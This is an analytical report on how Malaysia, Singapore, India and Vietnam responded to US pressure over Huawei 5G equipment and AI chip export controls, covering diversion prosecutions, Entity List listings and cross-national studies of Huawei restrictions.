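In June 2026 the new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia had not ratified its trade agreement with the United States, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). In July he said the government would assess the agreement and consult MPs before deciding whether to ratify it, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). Neither government is known to have announced since then that the agreement has taken effect. Five opposition MPs have sued over the agreement, and the government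 has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to The Star's *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal* (2026).

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court removed much of Malaysia's reason to ratify the agreement by striking down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers, including the agreement's 19% rate. Yin had warned that such a ruling could void the agreement, but the court ruled on the tariffs, and the agreement has no clause that cancels it if they fall. The ruling did weaken the American threat in Article 5.3, which lets Washington restore the original tariff if Malaysia harms essential American interests by signing a trade deal with another country. That tariff came from one of the orders the court rejected.

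Washington has since used other laws to rebuild its tariffs. In July 2026 it put a 10% duty on Malaysian goods under Section 301, a law on unfair trade practices, because Malaysia had not banned imports made with forced labour. This was the lowest rate for any Southeast Asian country, according to The Star's *Malaysia faces 10% duty under US’s new Section 301 tariffs* (2026). The headline rate is lower than the one Malaysia had negotiated and far below the 24% the ministry had warned of.

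That advantage may not last. Yusof (2026) reports in *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* that the rate depends on promised forced-labour reforms. Malaysia had made a similar promise in the unratified agreement, so Washington may get that part of the deal without the rest. Washington was also preparing country-specific duties after an investigation into excess industrial capacity, according to Reuters' *Trump administration set to unveil new tariffs after excess industrial capacity probe* (2026). If Malaysia's new rate is high, ratification could become attractive again.

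For now, no treaty requires Malaysia to align with American export controls. Its chip permit requirement remains in force because it is based on Malaysia's own Strategic Trade Act, which the American court ruling does not affect.

### Singapore's European 5G networks

Singapore reached the result Washington wanted on 5G without adopting the American policy. In 2020 its regulator awarded two nationwide 5G licences. Singtel, the largest operator, chose Ericsson as its main supplier, while StarHub and M1, which built a network together, chose Nokia. The government said it had not excluded any supplier and that operators had made their own choices, subject to its security and resilience requirements. Huawei could still supply smaller local networks.

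Singapore's prime minister at the time, Lee Hsien Loong, had questioned whether a supplier's nationality could make a network safe. In a 2019 speech, he said it was "quite unrealistic to expect 100% security" from any telephone system, whether it came from a friendly country or a hostile one, The Strategist reported. His argument supports inspecting and diversifying equipment more than it supports a ban.

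It is hard to know how freely the operators chose. Singapore's state investment company, Temasek, is the largest shareholder in Singtel, and the regulator judged the bids partly on security. Officials could have made their preferences clear without writing them down. Having no formal ban was still useful to Singapore, because China had no public decision to retaliate against and Singapore could change its position later without repealing anything.

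### Singapore's position on other countries' export controls

Singapore's strategic goods law covers items that international export-control groups have agreed to restrict. In February 2025 the government told parliament that it enforces these multilateral controls but is not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral controls. American limits on AI chips are unilateral, so sending an Nvidia chip from Singapore to China does not in itself break that law.

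After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Singapore restricted exports of electronics and military goods to Russia without a UN Security Council decision, so it does not reject such measures on principle. Evidently, it saw the invasion as a threat to small states but does not see Chinese AI that way.

Singapore's government also doesn't want companies to build their business on the gap in its law. In a joint notice in 2025, the customs service and trade ministry said Singapore did not condone businesses "deliberately using their association with Singapore" to evade other countries' export controls. WilmerHale's *The United States and Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement* (2025) points out that the notice covered the controls of all Singapore's trading partners, which would include China as well as the United States. Singapore also had a direct reason to want American goodwill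 at the time, because the Diffusion Rule was about to limit how many chips it could import.

### The server case

Singapore's fraud law covers some cases that its export law does not. American rules may require a licence for servers with advanced AI chips, so a company that sells them has to know who will receive them and asks the buyer to name the final user. A buyer who dishonestly gives a false answer commits fraud by false representation, which is a crime in Singapore whatever the reason for the lie.

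In February 2025 Singapore police and customs officers searched 22 places and arrested nine people. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about where the equipment would go. They valued the transactions at about $390 million. The law and home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the servers might contain Nvidia chips and had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, but that the government did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

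Prosecutors added charges of fraud and money laundering to the case in July 2026. RANE's *Singapore enforcement action highlights AI chip transshipment risk* (2026), citing Channel News Asia, says the charges brought four companies into the investigation over alleged false statements to Asus, Dell and Super Micro. Police also seized about $700,000 in bank funds and barred the sale of a house worth $42.4 million. No court is known to have ruled on the allegations.

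Singapore can use fraud law to punish conduct that weakens American export controls without declaring that it enforces those controls. Prosecutors must prove that someone made a dishonest statement, but they need not prove that a chip reached China or that anyone broke American law. The law is also neutral between the United States and China, since a company that lied to a Chinese supplier would commit the same offence.

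Singapore may have no fraud to prosecute if the buyer didn't lie, even if the chips went straight to a restricted Chinese buyer. The original buyer might have told the truth to a careless seller, or bought the servers honestly and resold them after its plans changed. Malaysia's permit applies to the shipment itself, so it could cover such a sale if officials found out about it.

### Why Nvidia's Singapore sales are not shipments

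The server case became public while American officials were investigating how DeepSeek had obtained its chips. Some commentators pointed to the suspiciously large share of sales that Nvidia's accounts attributed to Singapore, a country of six million people. Malay Mail (2025) put it at about 22% of revenue.

Nvidia answered that it reports revenue by where it bills customers, not where it ships the goods. If an American cloud company buys $100 million of chips for a data centre in Texas through a subsidiary in Singapore, Nvidia records the $100 million as revenue from Singapore, although the chips never go there. For its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia reported that customers billed in Singapore provided 18% of its revenue, while shipments to Singapore provided less than 2%. Singapore's government put physical deliveries even lower, at under 1%.

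The billing figure is therefore very poor evidence of smuggling, but the shipping figure does not rule it out. Nvidia's revenue was about $130 billion that year, so 2% would be $2.6 billion, which could include several cases the size of the one in court. Nvidia also sells many chips to companies that build them into servers elsewhere, so a finished server that Dell later delivers to Singapore might not appear in Nvidia's figure for shipments there.

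Singapore's trade ministry also cited Nvidia's statement that there was no indication that DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore. But Nvidia was describing its own customers, and customers can deceive a seller, as allegedly happened in the server case. Only records that track individual chips, or inspections of the places where the chips are supposed to be, could establish whether DeepSeek obtained them from Singapore.

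### Megaspeed and the problem of verifying end users

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out AI computing power, shows how hard such checks can be. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). In October 2025 the Republican senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate the company. He described it as a spin-off from a Chinese state-owned cloud company and said it had received billions of dollars' worth of American chips, possibly in breach of export laws (Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025)).

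American officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and Nvidia stopped selling to it the following month. This account comes from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, summarised in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In June 2025 American officials inspected Megaspeed in person with Singapore's law enforcement officers, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore was therefore willing to help with an American inspection even though it doesn't enforce the American rule.

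Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation into possible export-control violations. Megaspeed says it cooperated with the American inspections and takes export laws seriously. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A careful count would help, but because Megaspeed is paying for it, outsiders will want to see how the law firm matched the chips it found to those Megaspeed bought.

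Even a complete count of the chips would not settle who owns Megaspeed. Ownership matters because the American licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers, which BIS clarified in May 2026, also applies outside China. If Cotton's description is right and a Chinese parent still controlled Megaspeed when it bought the chips, the purchases could have been illegal even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia.

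The other is who uses the chips. An inspector can read serial numbers in a server hall without learning which company is logged in from another country. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company, operated Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre for the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). If the report is correct, the chips may never have left Malaysia, in which case Malaysia's export permit would not have applied. American law also generally allowed such rentals before November 2026, although a company could still have broken the law in obtaining its chips.

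On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but the rule does not state that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. BIS will apply a presumption of denial to applications for licences to supply the companies.

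The listing should not count as proof against the seven companies, because it rests on a risk, which is much easier to establish than a crime. American and Singaporean investigations were both still open when BIS acted, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). The listing came about 17 months after the joint inspection, and Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 probably did more to limit the company's supply. Neither step recovers the chips Megaspeed already had.

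Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before Congress in early December as the case drew lawmakers' attention. US officials have accused a former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information. He was due to testify again on 10 December in a closed hearing of the House Intelligence Committee, Shepardson and Freifeld report. Closed testimony may help investigators, but other governments will not learn from it how Nvidia checked a customer of this size before selling to it. Lawmakers have also put a chip-tracking requirement into the defence bill.

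### Malaysia's response to the listing

Malaysia reacted to the Entity List decision within a day. On 24 November its trade ministry said it would advise data-centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services, according to The Star's *Malaysia tells data centres to cut off firms on US blacklist* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms* reported that the investment authority was to issue the notice.

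The Malaysian advice is close to the cooperation against Entity List companies that Article 5.2 of the unratified trade agreement provides for. It goes further in one respect, because the American listing mainly restricts what others may supply to those companies, while the advice also covers renting them space. But Malaysia gives this advice by choice and can withdraw it at any time. Advice also gives Beijing less to object to than a law would. Its weakness is that an operator who ignores it may face no Malaysian penalty, only the risk of American ones.

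Malaysia loses little by cutting off seven companies, but it would lose far more if Chinese customers in general left. Data centres and cloud computing attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (around $30 billion) of investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). The new American limits on remote access threaten projects that depend on Chinese demand for AI, and investors and lenders have begun to reassess the risks in Johor. Malaysia could protect its supply of Nvidia chips by checking tenants more strictly, but it would then turn away some of the tenants for whom developers had planned the buildings.

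## India and Vietnam: excluding Huawei for their own reasons

India and Vietnam both border China, and both have fought a war with it since 1960. Both buy Russian weapons and avoid formal alliances. Each kept Huawei out of its early 5G plans, as Washington wanted. India still excludes the company, but Vietnam's state operators began buying 5G equipment from Huawei and ZTE in 2025, five years after Vietnam promised Washington not to use it.

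### India before and after the border clash

India did not oppose Huawei at first. In December 2019 its communications ministry announced that all suppliers, including Chinese ones, could take part in 5G trials (Tirkey 2020, *The 5G Dilemma*). By then Washington had been warning other governments about Huawei for more than a year. Two of India's three big private operators, Bharti Airtel and Vodafone Idea, used a lot of Chinese equipment in their 4G networks. The third, Reliance Jio, had bought from Samsung.

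On 15 June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan Valley, on the disputed Himalayan border. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths. Within weeks India banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, and told its state telephone companies to keep Chinese equipment out of their 4G upgrades. It also required companies from neighbouring countries to get security clearance for public contracts.

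In May 2021 India's telecom department approved 5G trials with equipment from Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung and C-DOT, an Indian government research centre. The operator Jio would also test its own technology. The department announced no ban on Huawei or ZTE, but neither was among the approved suppliers, and China's embassy expressed regret.

The American arguments changed little between December 2019 and May 2021, while relations on India's border with China changed completely. The United States did extend its foreign direct product rule to Huawei's chips a month before the clash at Galwan, which gave every government a reason to doubt Huawei's supplies. But that rule can't explain why India banned TikTok or screened bidders for public contracts. India was restricting Chinese business in general, including telecoms. American warnings may have shaped what officials did about Huawei, but the deaths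 at Galwan better explain the timing.

### How the trusted-source system works

In December 2020 the Indian cabinet's security committee approved a security directive that turned the exclusion into a permanent procedure. The telecom department then amended the operators' licences. Since 15 June 2021 operators have had to follow these steps to connect new equipment.

1. The operator tells the National Cyber Security Coordinator, through a government website, what it wants to buy and from whom.
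2. The supplier gives details of its products and of where their critical components come from.
3. A committee headed by the deputy national security adviser decides whether to trust the supplier and the product.
4. If the committee approves both, the operator may connect the equipment. The government can also list suppliers from which nobody may buy.

The rules name no country, and American and Swedish suppliers need approval too. Operators may keep and maintain equipment they already have. India therefore avoided most of the replacement cost that European operators complain about, but Huawei equipment stayed in its older networks.

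Huang, Deegan and colleagues rank restrictions by how much they hurt a foreign company in *Varieties of public-private co-governance on cybersecurity within the digital trade*. The mildest leave the choice to the market, stricter ones require suppliers to pass a test before they can sell, and the harshest ban a company's sales outright or also stop it from buying. India's system is formally a test, but for Huawei it has worked much like a ban on new 5G sales. When Indian operators launched 5G in October 2022, Airtel had chosen Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung, and Jio had chosen Ericsson and Nokia.

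India keeps its security judgement confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials found anything wrong with Huawei's products or simply distrust the company because it is Chinese. The secrecy helps the government by giving Huawei much less to dispute than it had in Costa Rica, where it could challenge a published rule on treaty membership in court.

### Where India has resisted Washington

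India had been in the most favoured country group under American export rules since 2018, so its placement in the AI Diffusion Rule's middle group, with capped chip imports, was a snub. Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, says the cap made it harder for India to train large models, and credits closer cooperation under Trump with reversing it. That cooperation deserves only part of the credit, because BIS never enforced the cap and abandoned the rule for every country in May 2025, nine months before India joined Pax Silica.

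The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the rule in November 2026. India can get chips without a quota, and it is not among the five countries that now need licences because of diversion risks. This access is not guaranteed, because the Commerce Secretary can add countries to that list. Under the new rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions or a lower export-control status.

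India has also refused to break with Russia. It bought Russian S-400 air defence missiles despite the threat of American sanctions, and it became a major buyer of discounted Russian oil after the invasion of Ukraine. In August 2025 Trump added a 25% tariff on Indian goods over the oil purchases, which brought the total to 50%. Mohan adds that Trump's involvement in the conflict between India and Pakistan that May revived an old Indian suspicion that Washington favours Pakistan.

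This quarrel was an accidental test of why India excluded Huawei. If it had done so mainly to please Washington, it had little reason to continue in late 2025. Relations with Beijing were also improving, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi had visited China in August for the first time in seven years. Yet India is not known to have approved Huawei for 5G.

### Pax Silica and the 2026 trade framework

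India joined Pax Silica after the first signatories, signing the declaration on 20 February 2026 during an AI summit in New Delhi. India and the United States also issued a statement on an AI Opportunity Partnership, which treats minerals, energy and chip manufacturing as the physical basis of AI, according to NDTV's *India, US unveil ambitious AI pact to shape global tech order*.

India and the United States both had practical reasons to cooperate. Mohan argues that no other partner can offer India as much computing power or research, while the United States wants India's engineers, its market and an alternative to Chinese mineral processing. American companies were already investing heavily in India. Google, for example, planned a $15 billion AI centre in Visakhapatnam.

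Descriptions of Pax Silica differ. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called it an alliance to counter Chinese AI efforts. India's foreign ministry spoke of resilient supply chains, critical minerals and "trusted compute", and did not mention China, according to News On AIR's *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone* (2026). India's description is closer to what it signed, because the declaration does not oblige members to adopt American export controls. Onmanorama's *India, US deepen tech ties under Pax Silica* (2026) reported that senior officials meeting in Washington in April agreed to advance the cooperation, particularly on AI and critical minerals.

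India was just as careful in its trade talks. The framework in India's Ministry of Commerce & Industry's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), published on 7 February, includes these terms on technology:

- The two countries will "significantly increase" trade in technology, including the processors used for AI and other data-centre goods.
- India will end import licensing procedures that delay or limit sales of American information technology.
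- They will cooperate on export controls and on reviews of inbound and outbound investment.
- They will take "complementary actions" against the non-market policies of third parties, which presumably means China.

A promise to cooperate on export controls is much looser than Malaysia's commitment to align with all unilateral American controls. The statement does not mention Huawei or Russian oil, although Trump had announced that Modi agreed to stop buying it.

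New Delhi guarded the wording of the joint statement closely. The statement said India "intends" to buy $500 billion of American goods over five years. A White House fact sheet then said India had "committed" to it, and the White House revised the fact sheet after a controversy in India, according to Devdiscourse's *India-US joint statement remains basis for interim trade agreement* (2026). Mandelbaum (2026), in *President Trump Lowers IEEPA-Based Tariffs on India*, noted that the governments had published neither the full agreement nor a completion date. Later that month, the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs, including the 18% rate that India had just negotiated.

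### Vietnam's early avoidance of Huawei

In 2019 Vietnam was the only country in Southeast Asia that avoided Huawei on security grounds, according to The Strategist, though it had no explicit ban. Its largest operator, the army-owned Viettel, had worked with ZTE on 3G but used its own base stations for 4G, and in 2019 it tested a 5G network in Hanoi with Ericsson. Vietnam wanted to develop its own 5G technology, so avoiding Huawei also served its industrial policy.

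The Strategist concluded that Vietnam's decision to exclude Huawei came from a long-standing wariness of China and had little to do with Trump's ban. That is plausible, since China invaded Vietnam in 1979 and the two countries still dispute parts of the South China Sea. But Viettel's chief executive told Bloomberg in August 2019 that there had been reports that Huawei was unsafe, and that Viettel would choose safer suppliers. The American campaign was a large source of such reports, so it may have influenced Viettel even if nobody in Washington threatened Vietnam.

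Vietnam joined the Clean Network in 2020 and committed not to use 5G equipment from Huawei or ZTE, according to *Vietnam eyes new 5G deals with Chinese tech firms* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Star. This made Vietnam's existing policy a promise to Washington, but no treaty or Vietnamese law enforced it.

### The Chinese contracts of 2025

In April 2025 a consortium that included Huawei won a $23 million contract for 5G equipment in Vietnam. ZTE then won at least two antenna contracts, together worth more than $20 million, the first of which became public in September. These figures come from procurement records that Reuters examined (The Star, *Huawei, ZTE seal 5G deals in Vietnam after US tariffs*, 2025). Viettel also signed a 5G technology transfer agreement with Huawei in June.

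The contracts were small, together worth less than half of what Costa Rica's state operator agreed to pay Ericsson. Ericsson and Nokia supplied Vietnam's 5G core and had built much of the rest of the network. Huawei lost several other tenders that year.

Chinese companies may gain a larger role in Vietnam's 5G networks. Mobifone, the country's third-largest operator, has belonged to the police ministry since 2025. By March 2026 it was planning a tender that three people expected to give Chinese companies a substantial part of its 5G network. Two of them said the tender would leave out big cities, but a reporter had already seen a Huawei 5G station on a Mobifone tower in central Ho Chi Minh City, close to the American consulate.

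At a meeting of Western officials in Hanoi in late 2025, an American official warned that the contracts could endanger Vietnam's access to advanced American technology. In February 2026, American officials told a visiting Vietnamese delegation that relying on untrusted suppliers could put future American investment at risk. The United States is not known to have carried out either threat. Western officials also discussed sealing off the areas with Chinese equipment from the rest of the network. Innocenzo Genna, a telecommunications lawyer, told Reuters that antenna suppliers could still gain access to network data.

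### Price, Beijing or tariffs

Reuters found direct evidence for only one motive, price. A person at Viettel said Chinese technology was cheaper, and Vietnamese officials have argued that it is cheap and reliable. Price can explain why an operator would want Chinese antennas, but Huawei was already cheaper in 2019, when Viettel avoided it, so price doesn't explain why the government became willing to allow them.

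Warmer relations with Beijing are a better explanation for the change. In the same period, Vietnam moved ahead with cross-border railways and economic zones near the Chinese border, which it had previously rejected as security risks. Mobifone's talks also came shortly before a planned visit to China by Vietnam's top leader, To Lam. This evidence is circumstantial, since nobody has described an order to favour Chinese suppliers, but two of Reuters' sources mentioned possible quotas for Chinese companies in the Mobifone tender. Adopting quotas would strongly suggest a political motive, because Chinese suppliers wouldn't need them if they could win on price.

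The argument that US tariffs pushed Vietnam towards Huawei and ZTE rests on timing. Huawei's consortium won its contract in April, weeks after Trump announced steep tariffs on Vietnamese goods, and ZTE's first contract became public a month after the tariffs took effect. Reuters could not establish a link. A public tender usually takes longer than a few weeks, so the buyer had probably started the April purchase before it knew about the tariffs. Vietnam also did not act as if it wanted to retaliate. CSIS's *Missed Opportunity* says the tariffs shook Hanoi but that it favoured "pragmatic engagement over confrontation". The tariffs may still have made American goodwill look less reliable, and so less worth paying extra for.

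### Vietnam's export controls and what it wants in return

Vietnam moved away from Washington on 5G but closer to it on export controls. On 10 October 2025 it issued Decree 259, which regulates weapons and dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. The decree's catalogue groups dual-use goods into ten main categories, including electronics, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam new decree on strategic trade control* (2025). Companies need licences to export these goods or move them through Vietnam. The trade ministry leads the licensing, according to LuatVietnam's *Two types of licenses for export and transshipment of dual-use goods*.

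The decree gives Vietnamese officials a legal basis for stopping some diversion, but it differs from American policy. It covers dual-use goods that can help develop, produce or deploy weapons, according to VietnamPlus' *Government issues decree on strategic trade control*. A Chinese company's purchase of AI chips for a commercial chatbot might fall outside that definition, although American rules would restrict it.

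American pressure probably mattered more here than it had on 5G. Reuters reported in April 2025 that Vietnam was preparing tighter controls on sensitive exports to China in the hope of avoiding tariffs. The decree came out 16 days before Vietnam and the United States announced a framework for a trade agreement. Vietnam also had another reason to act, since a 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires every state to control goods related to weapons of mass destruction, but that obligation was already 21 years old.

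In return, Vietnam wants to be removed from two country groups in the American export regulations: D:1, which covers national security, and D:3, which covers chemical and biological weapons. Because Vietnam is in D:1, advanced AI chips bound for it have also needed a licence since 2023. BIS left Vietnam off the list of five countries in November 2026, but this did not spare it the licence requirement, which already applied.

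Trump told To Lam on 20 February 2026 that he would instruct agencies to remove Vietnam from the groups soon, according to *Party General Secretary To Lam meets US President Donald Trump* from Vietnam's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Vietnam Eyes Strategic Tech Leap* (2026) reported a weaker promise, that agencies would "consider" it. In June Vietnamese leaders were still asking a visiting American official for the change, according to *Việt Nam muốn Mỹ chấm dứt điều tra Mục 301* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam. The Straits Times' *Vietnam says trade talks with US nearly completed; US officials more cautious* (2026) reported that in October an American trade official suggested selling Vietnam "super-intelligence hardware" to reduce its trade surplus, while the country still faced restrictions on the most advanced technology.

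There is no public evidence that Washington delayed the change because of Huawei. One of Reuters' sources said secure 5G had come up in the tariff talks, but not prominently. The tariffs under discussion are now higher. American trade officials have proposed an extra tariff of up to 35% on Vietnamese goods, or 20% if Vietnam signs the trade agreement, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam offers unprecedented commitments in US trade talks* (2026). Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam-US trade negotiations nearly complete, with only few technical issues remaining* (2026) reported that Vietnam's foreign ministry said on 26 November that only a few technical issues remained.

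### Telling compliance from a country's own choice

Official explanations are a poor guide to whether a government acted under pressure, because a government that gives in has reason to call the decision its own. The order of events is a better guide, and what the government asks for afterwards also helps. India changed its policy after a border clash, when the United States had already been pressing it for a long time, and is not known to have asked for a reward for excluding Huawei. Vietnam issued its export decree after a new American threat and has repeatedly asked for a reward connected with export controls.

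India kept Huawei out even during its worst quarrel with Washington in years, which is strong evidence that American goodwill was not the main reason. Vietnam began to admit Chinese suppliers while American officials were still objecting, so pressure alone was evidently not enough to keep them out, though it could have helped while Vietnam also distrusted Beijing. Nguyen Hung, a supply-chain specialist at RMIT University Vietnam, told Reuters that Vietnam had long taken a "wait-and-see approach" under Western pressure. This is hard to reconcile with The Strategist's view that Vietnam had decided for itself, though both may be partly right.

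Neither country published a ban, but Vietnam's policy proved much easier to reverse. Its operators could accept a Chinese bid without the government repealing a law or announcing a change, and Western governments had to infer the new policy from individual tenders. In India, operators can't connect Huawei's equipment unless a security committee approves it. The committee could approve one product quietly without any change in the law, and a lasting border settlement with China would make that easier. But officials would be accountable for the decision, and operators that have spent four years building 5G with Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung would need a good reason to add another supplier.

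## What explains who agreed, and on which issue

Most governments that Washington has pressed have agreed to part of what it asked. The table shows where twelve of them stood in early December 2026. A dash means the issue has played little part in a government's known dealings with Washington. The last column leaves out Pax Silica because its declaration is not binding.

| Government | Chinese vendors in 5G | Stopping AI chips from reaching China | Chipmaking equipment | Huawei AI chips or cloud | General promise to align |
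|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Full removal due by end of 2027 | – | – | – | None known |
| Germany | Out of the core by end of 2026; antennas stay for now | – | – | – | None known |
| Netherlands | Barred from the core | – | Licences for EUV and immersion DUV machines; servicing largely allowed | – | None known |
| Japan | Excluded without a formal ban | – | Licences for 23 types of equipment | – | None known |
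| Costa Rica | Excluded by decree | – | – | – | None known |
| Brazil | Allowed, except in the government's own network | No national control known; US licences needed since November 2026 | – | Federal bodies use Huawei products | Endorsed Clean Network principles in 2020 |
| UAE | Allowed | Approved companies accept US conditions | – | G42 gave up Chinese hardware | Promised to bring technology rules closer to US ones |
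| Saudi Arabia | Allowed | Humain buys under US licences | – | Huawei cloud in Riyadh; Humain avoids Huawei | None known |
| Malaysia | Allowed in the second network | National export permit | – | No ban; government disowned an Ascend project | All US export controls, signed but not ratified |
| Singapore | No ban; main networks use European suppliers | Prosecutes buyers who lie to sellers | – | – | None known |
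| India | Excluded through supplier approval | Promised to cooperate on export controls | – | – | None beyond that promise |
| Vietnam | Avoided until 2025, now buying | Licences for dual-use goods, which may miss commercial AI chips | – | – | Clean Network commitment in 2020, since broken |

Five of these governments let Chinese vendors supply commercial 5G networks without a national restriction: Brazil, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Vietnam. In all but Brazil, either the government has adopted export controls that could cover some chips or the main AI company has accepted American conditions. A country's position on 5G therefore doesn't reliably predict its position on chips.

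Twelve governments are too few to show which national characteristics matter, especially because Washington singled out many of them for pressure. Researchers have compared far more countries, but only on 5G.

### Seventy states in October 2021

Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2023), in *The US Way or Huawei?*, studied 70 states from the top third of the world's economies by size. They used news reports to score each state's position on Huawei as of 15 October 2021.

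| Score | Position on Huawei's 5G equipment | States | Governments from the table above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full use without apparent restrictions | 18 | Saudi Arabia, UAE |
| 2 | Open approach, with full use likely later | 23 | Brazil |
| 3 | Considerable restrictions, a 5G security agreement with the US, or major operators choosing other suppliers | 23 | Germany, India, Malaysia, Netherlands, Singapore, Vietnam |
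| 4 | Full ban | 6 | Britain, Japan |

Costa Rica was not in the sample.

The researchers used ordered logit models, which suit rankings in which the distance between steps is unknown. The models assume that each government has an underlying reluctance to accept Huawei, and that its score rises by one each time this reluctance passes a cut-off point. They estimate how strongly a characteristic, such as hosting American troops, is associated with greater or lesser reluctance.

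Reliance on American protection had the clearest link to rejecting Huawei. In the model, a state with the fewest American troops had a 44% chance of using Huawei freely and a 2% chance of banning it. For a state with the most troops, the chances were 5% and 25%, so a full ban was still unlikely. States that bought more of their weapons from the United States also tended to be more hostile to Huawei. An alliance or partnership with Washington was associated with almost three times the odds of a higher score for hostility to Huawei (a coefficient of 1.048), but this result was less certain statistically.

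Christie and colleagues found that trade with the United States had no detectable effect on states' positions on Huawei, whether measured by imports, exports or the total. States that bought a larger share of their imports from China were somewhat more accepting of Huawei, but the share of exports going to China made no clear difference. Larger economies and bigger military spenders were more likely to reject the company, while distance from Beijing did not matter.

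These results are correlations. A government that fears China has its own reasons both to host American troops and to distrust Huawei, so the two could go together even if American pressure achieved nothing. Part of the link also comes from how the scale was built, because a 5G security agreement with Washington was enough for a score of 3, and America's friends were the most likely to sign one. The researchers tested security ties, trade and national power in separate models, since 70 cases cannot support many variables at once, so they did not check whether the link with American troops held after accounting for a country's wealth.

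The published results also list five cut-off points, although a four-point scale needs only three. The coefficients may come from a six-category version that the researchers ran as a check and say gave substantially the same results.

Policies have changed a good deal since the 2021 scores. Malaysia and Vietnam both scored 3 and have since let Chinese vendors in. Canada, which also scored 3, banned Huawei in May 2022. Counts also depend on how a ban is defined. Cullen International's *Update on 5G security measures across Europe* (2024) listed only Estonia, Germany, Romania and Sweden as EU countries with explicit bans. It included Germany, where Huawei's antennas remain, and left out Poland, which Christie and colleagues had scored as a full ban.

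*Technology War Frontier* (Li 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, uses a newer dataset that covers more countries with a cruder measure. It sorts 185 countries into those that restricted Chinese 5G equipment, about a fifth of them, and those that did not. Countries that received more American weapons were more likely to restrict the equipment, and those that received more Chinese weapons were less likely to. Unlike Christie and colleagues, Li found that countries with more Chinese trade were more likely to impose restrictions. But Li estimated trade largely from a country's GDP and its distance from China, so the result may only mean that larger economies restrict Huawei more often, as Christie and colleagues also found.

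### Restricting Huawei without announcing it

Scores like these don't show how a government reached its position. Krolikowski and Hall (2023), in *Non-decision decisions in the Huawei 5G dilemma*, compared Japan, Britain and Germany, three American allies that stood to lose a lot of trade with China. All three made it harder for Huawei to supply 5G equipment, but none made a single, explicit decision to exclude it. Britain blamed its ban on an American rule, and Germany split the decision into several smaller ones.

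Of the three countries, Japan excluded Huawei most quietly. In December 2018 the government announced that its buyers would consider security risks as well as price, without naming Huawei. The large operators soon said they would keep Huawei out of their 5G networks. Days later the communications ministry told companies applying for 5G frequencies to pay attention to the same guidance. Japan allocates frequencies directly instead of auctioning them, so operators had good reason to follow it. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe denied targeting any company or country, and Japan was the only one of the three to avoid major Chinese pressure over the decision.

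Fear of Chinese retaliation helps explain why so few governments in the table have a formal ban. It explains less well whether they exclude Huawei, since a government can be just as vague about letting the company in, as Vietnam has been.

### Reliance on American protection

If military dependence on the United States determined which countries agreed, the most dependent ones would accept most US requests and be especially careful about 5G because it is important for intelligence sharing. Britain and Japan fit this pattern well. Belfield also attributes the chip-producing countries' participation in export controls partly to alliance politics and partly to a shared concern about China.

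American military protection does not explain the Gulf states' decisions on Huawei. The UAE hosts American forces but gave up American fighter jets when the conditions included removing Huawei. Kuwait, Qatar and South Korea also host large American forces, but in 2021 Kuwait and Qatar scored 1 and South Korea scored 2. India excludes Huawei even though it has no American security guarantee.

Chou's *Technological Hedging under 5G Securitization and De-securitization* found a similar mismatch in Southeast Asia. The Philippines fears China much more than Indonesia does and has strengthened its security ties with Washington, but both countries kept Chinese 5G suppliers. Chou argues that a government without alternative technology and suppliers may keep working with Chinese companies even when it distrusts Beijing.

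Military dependence also cannot explain on its own why the same government refuses one American request and accepts another. The UAE relied on the United States for its defence both when it kept Huawei's antennas and when G42 gave up Chinese hardware. Security ties probably affect how seriously a government takes an American request, but something else determines which requests it accepts.

### Control of a chokepoint

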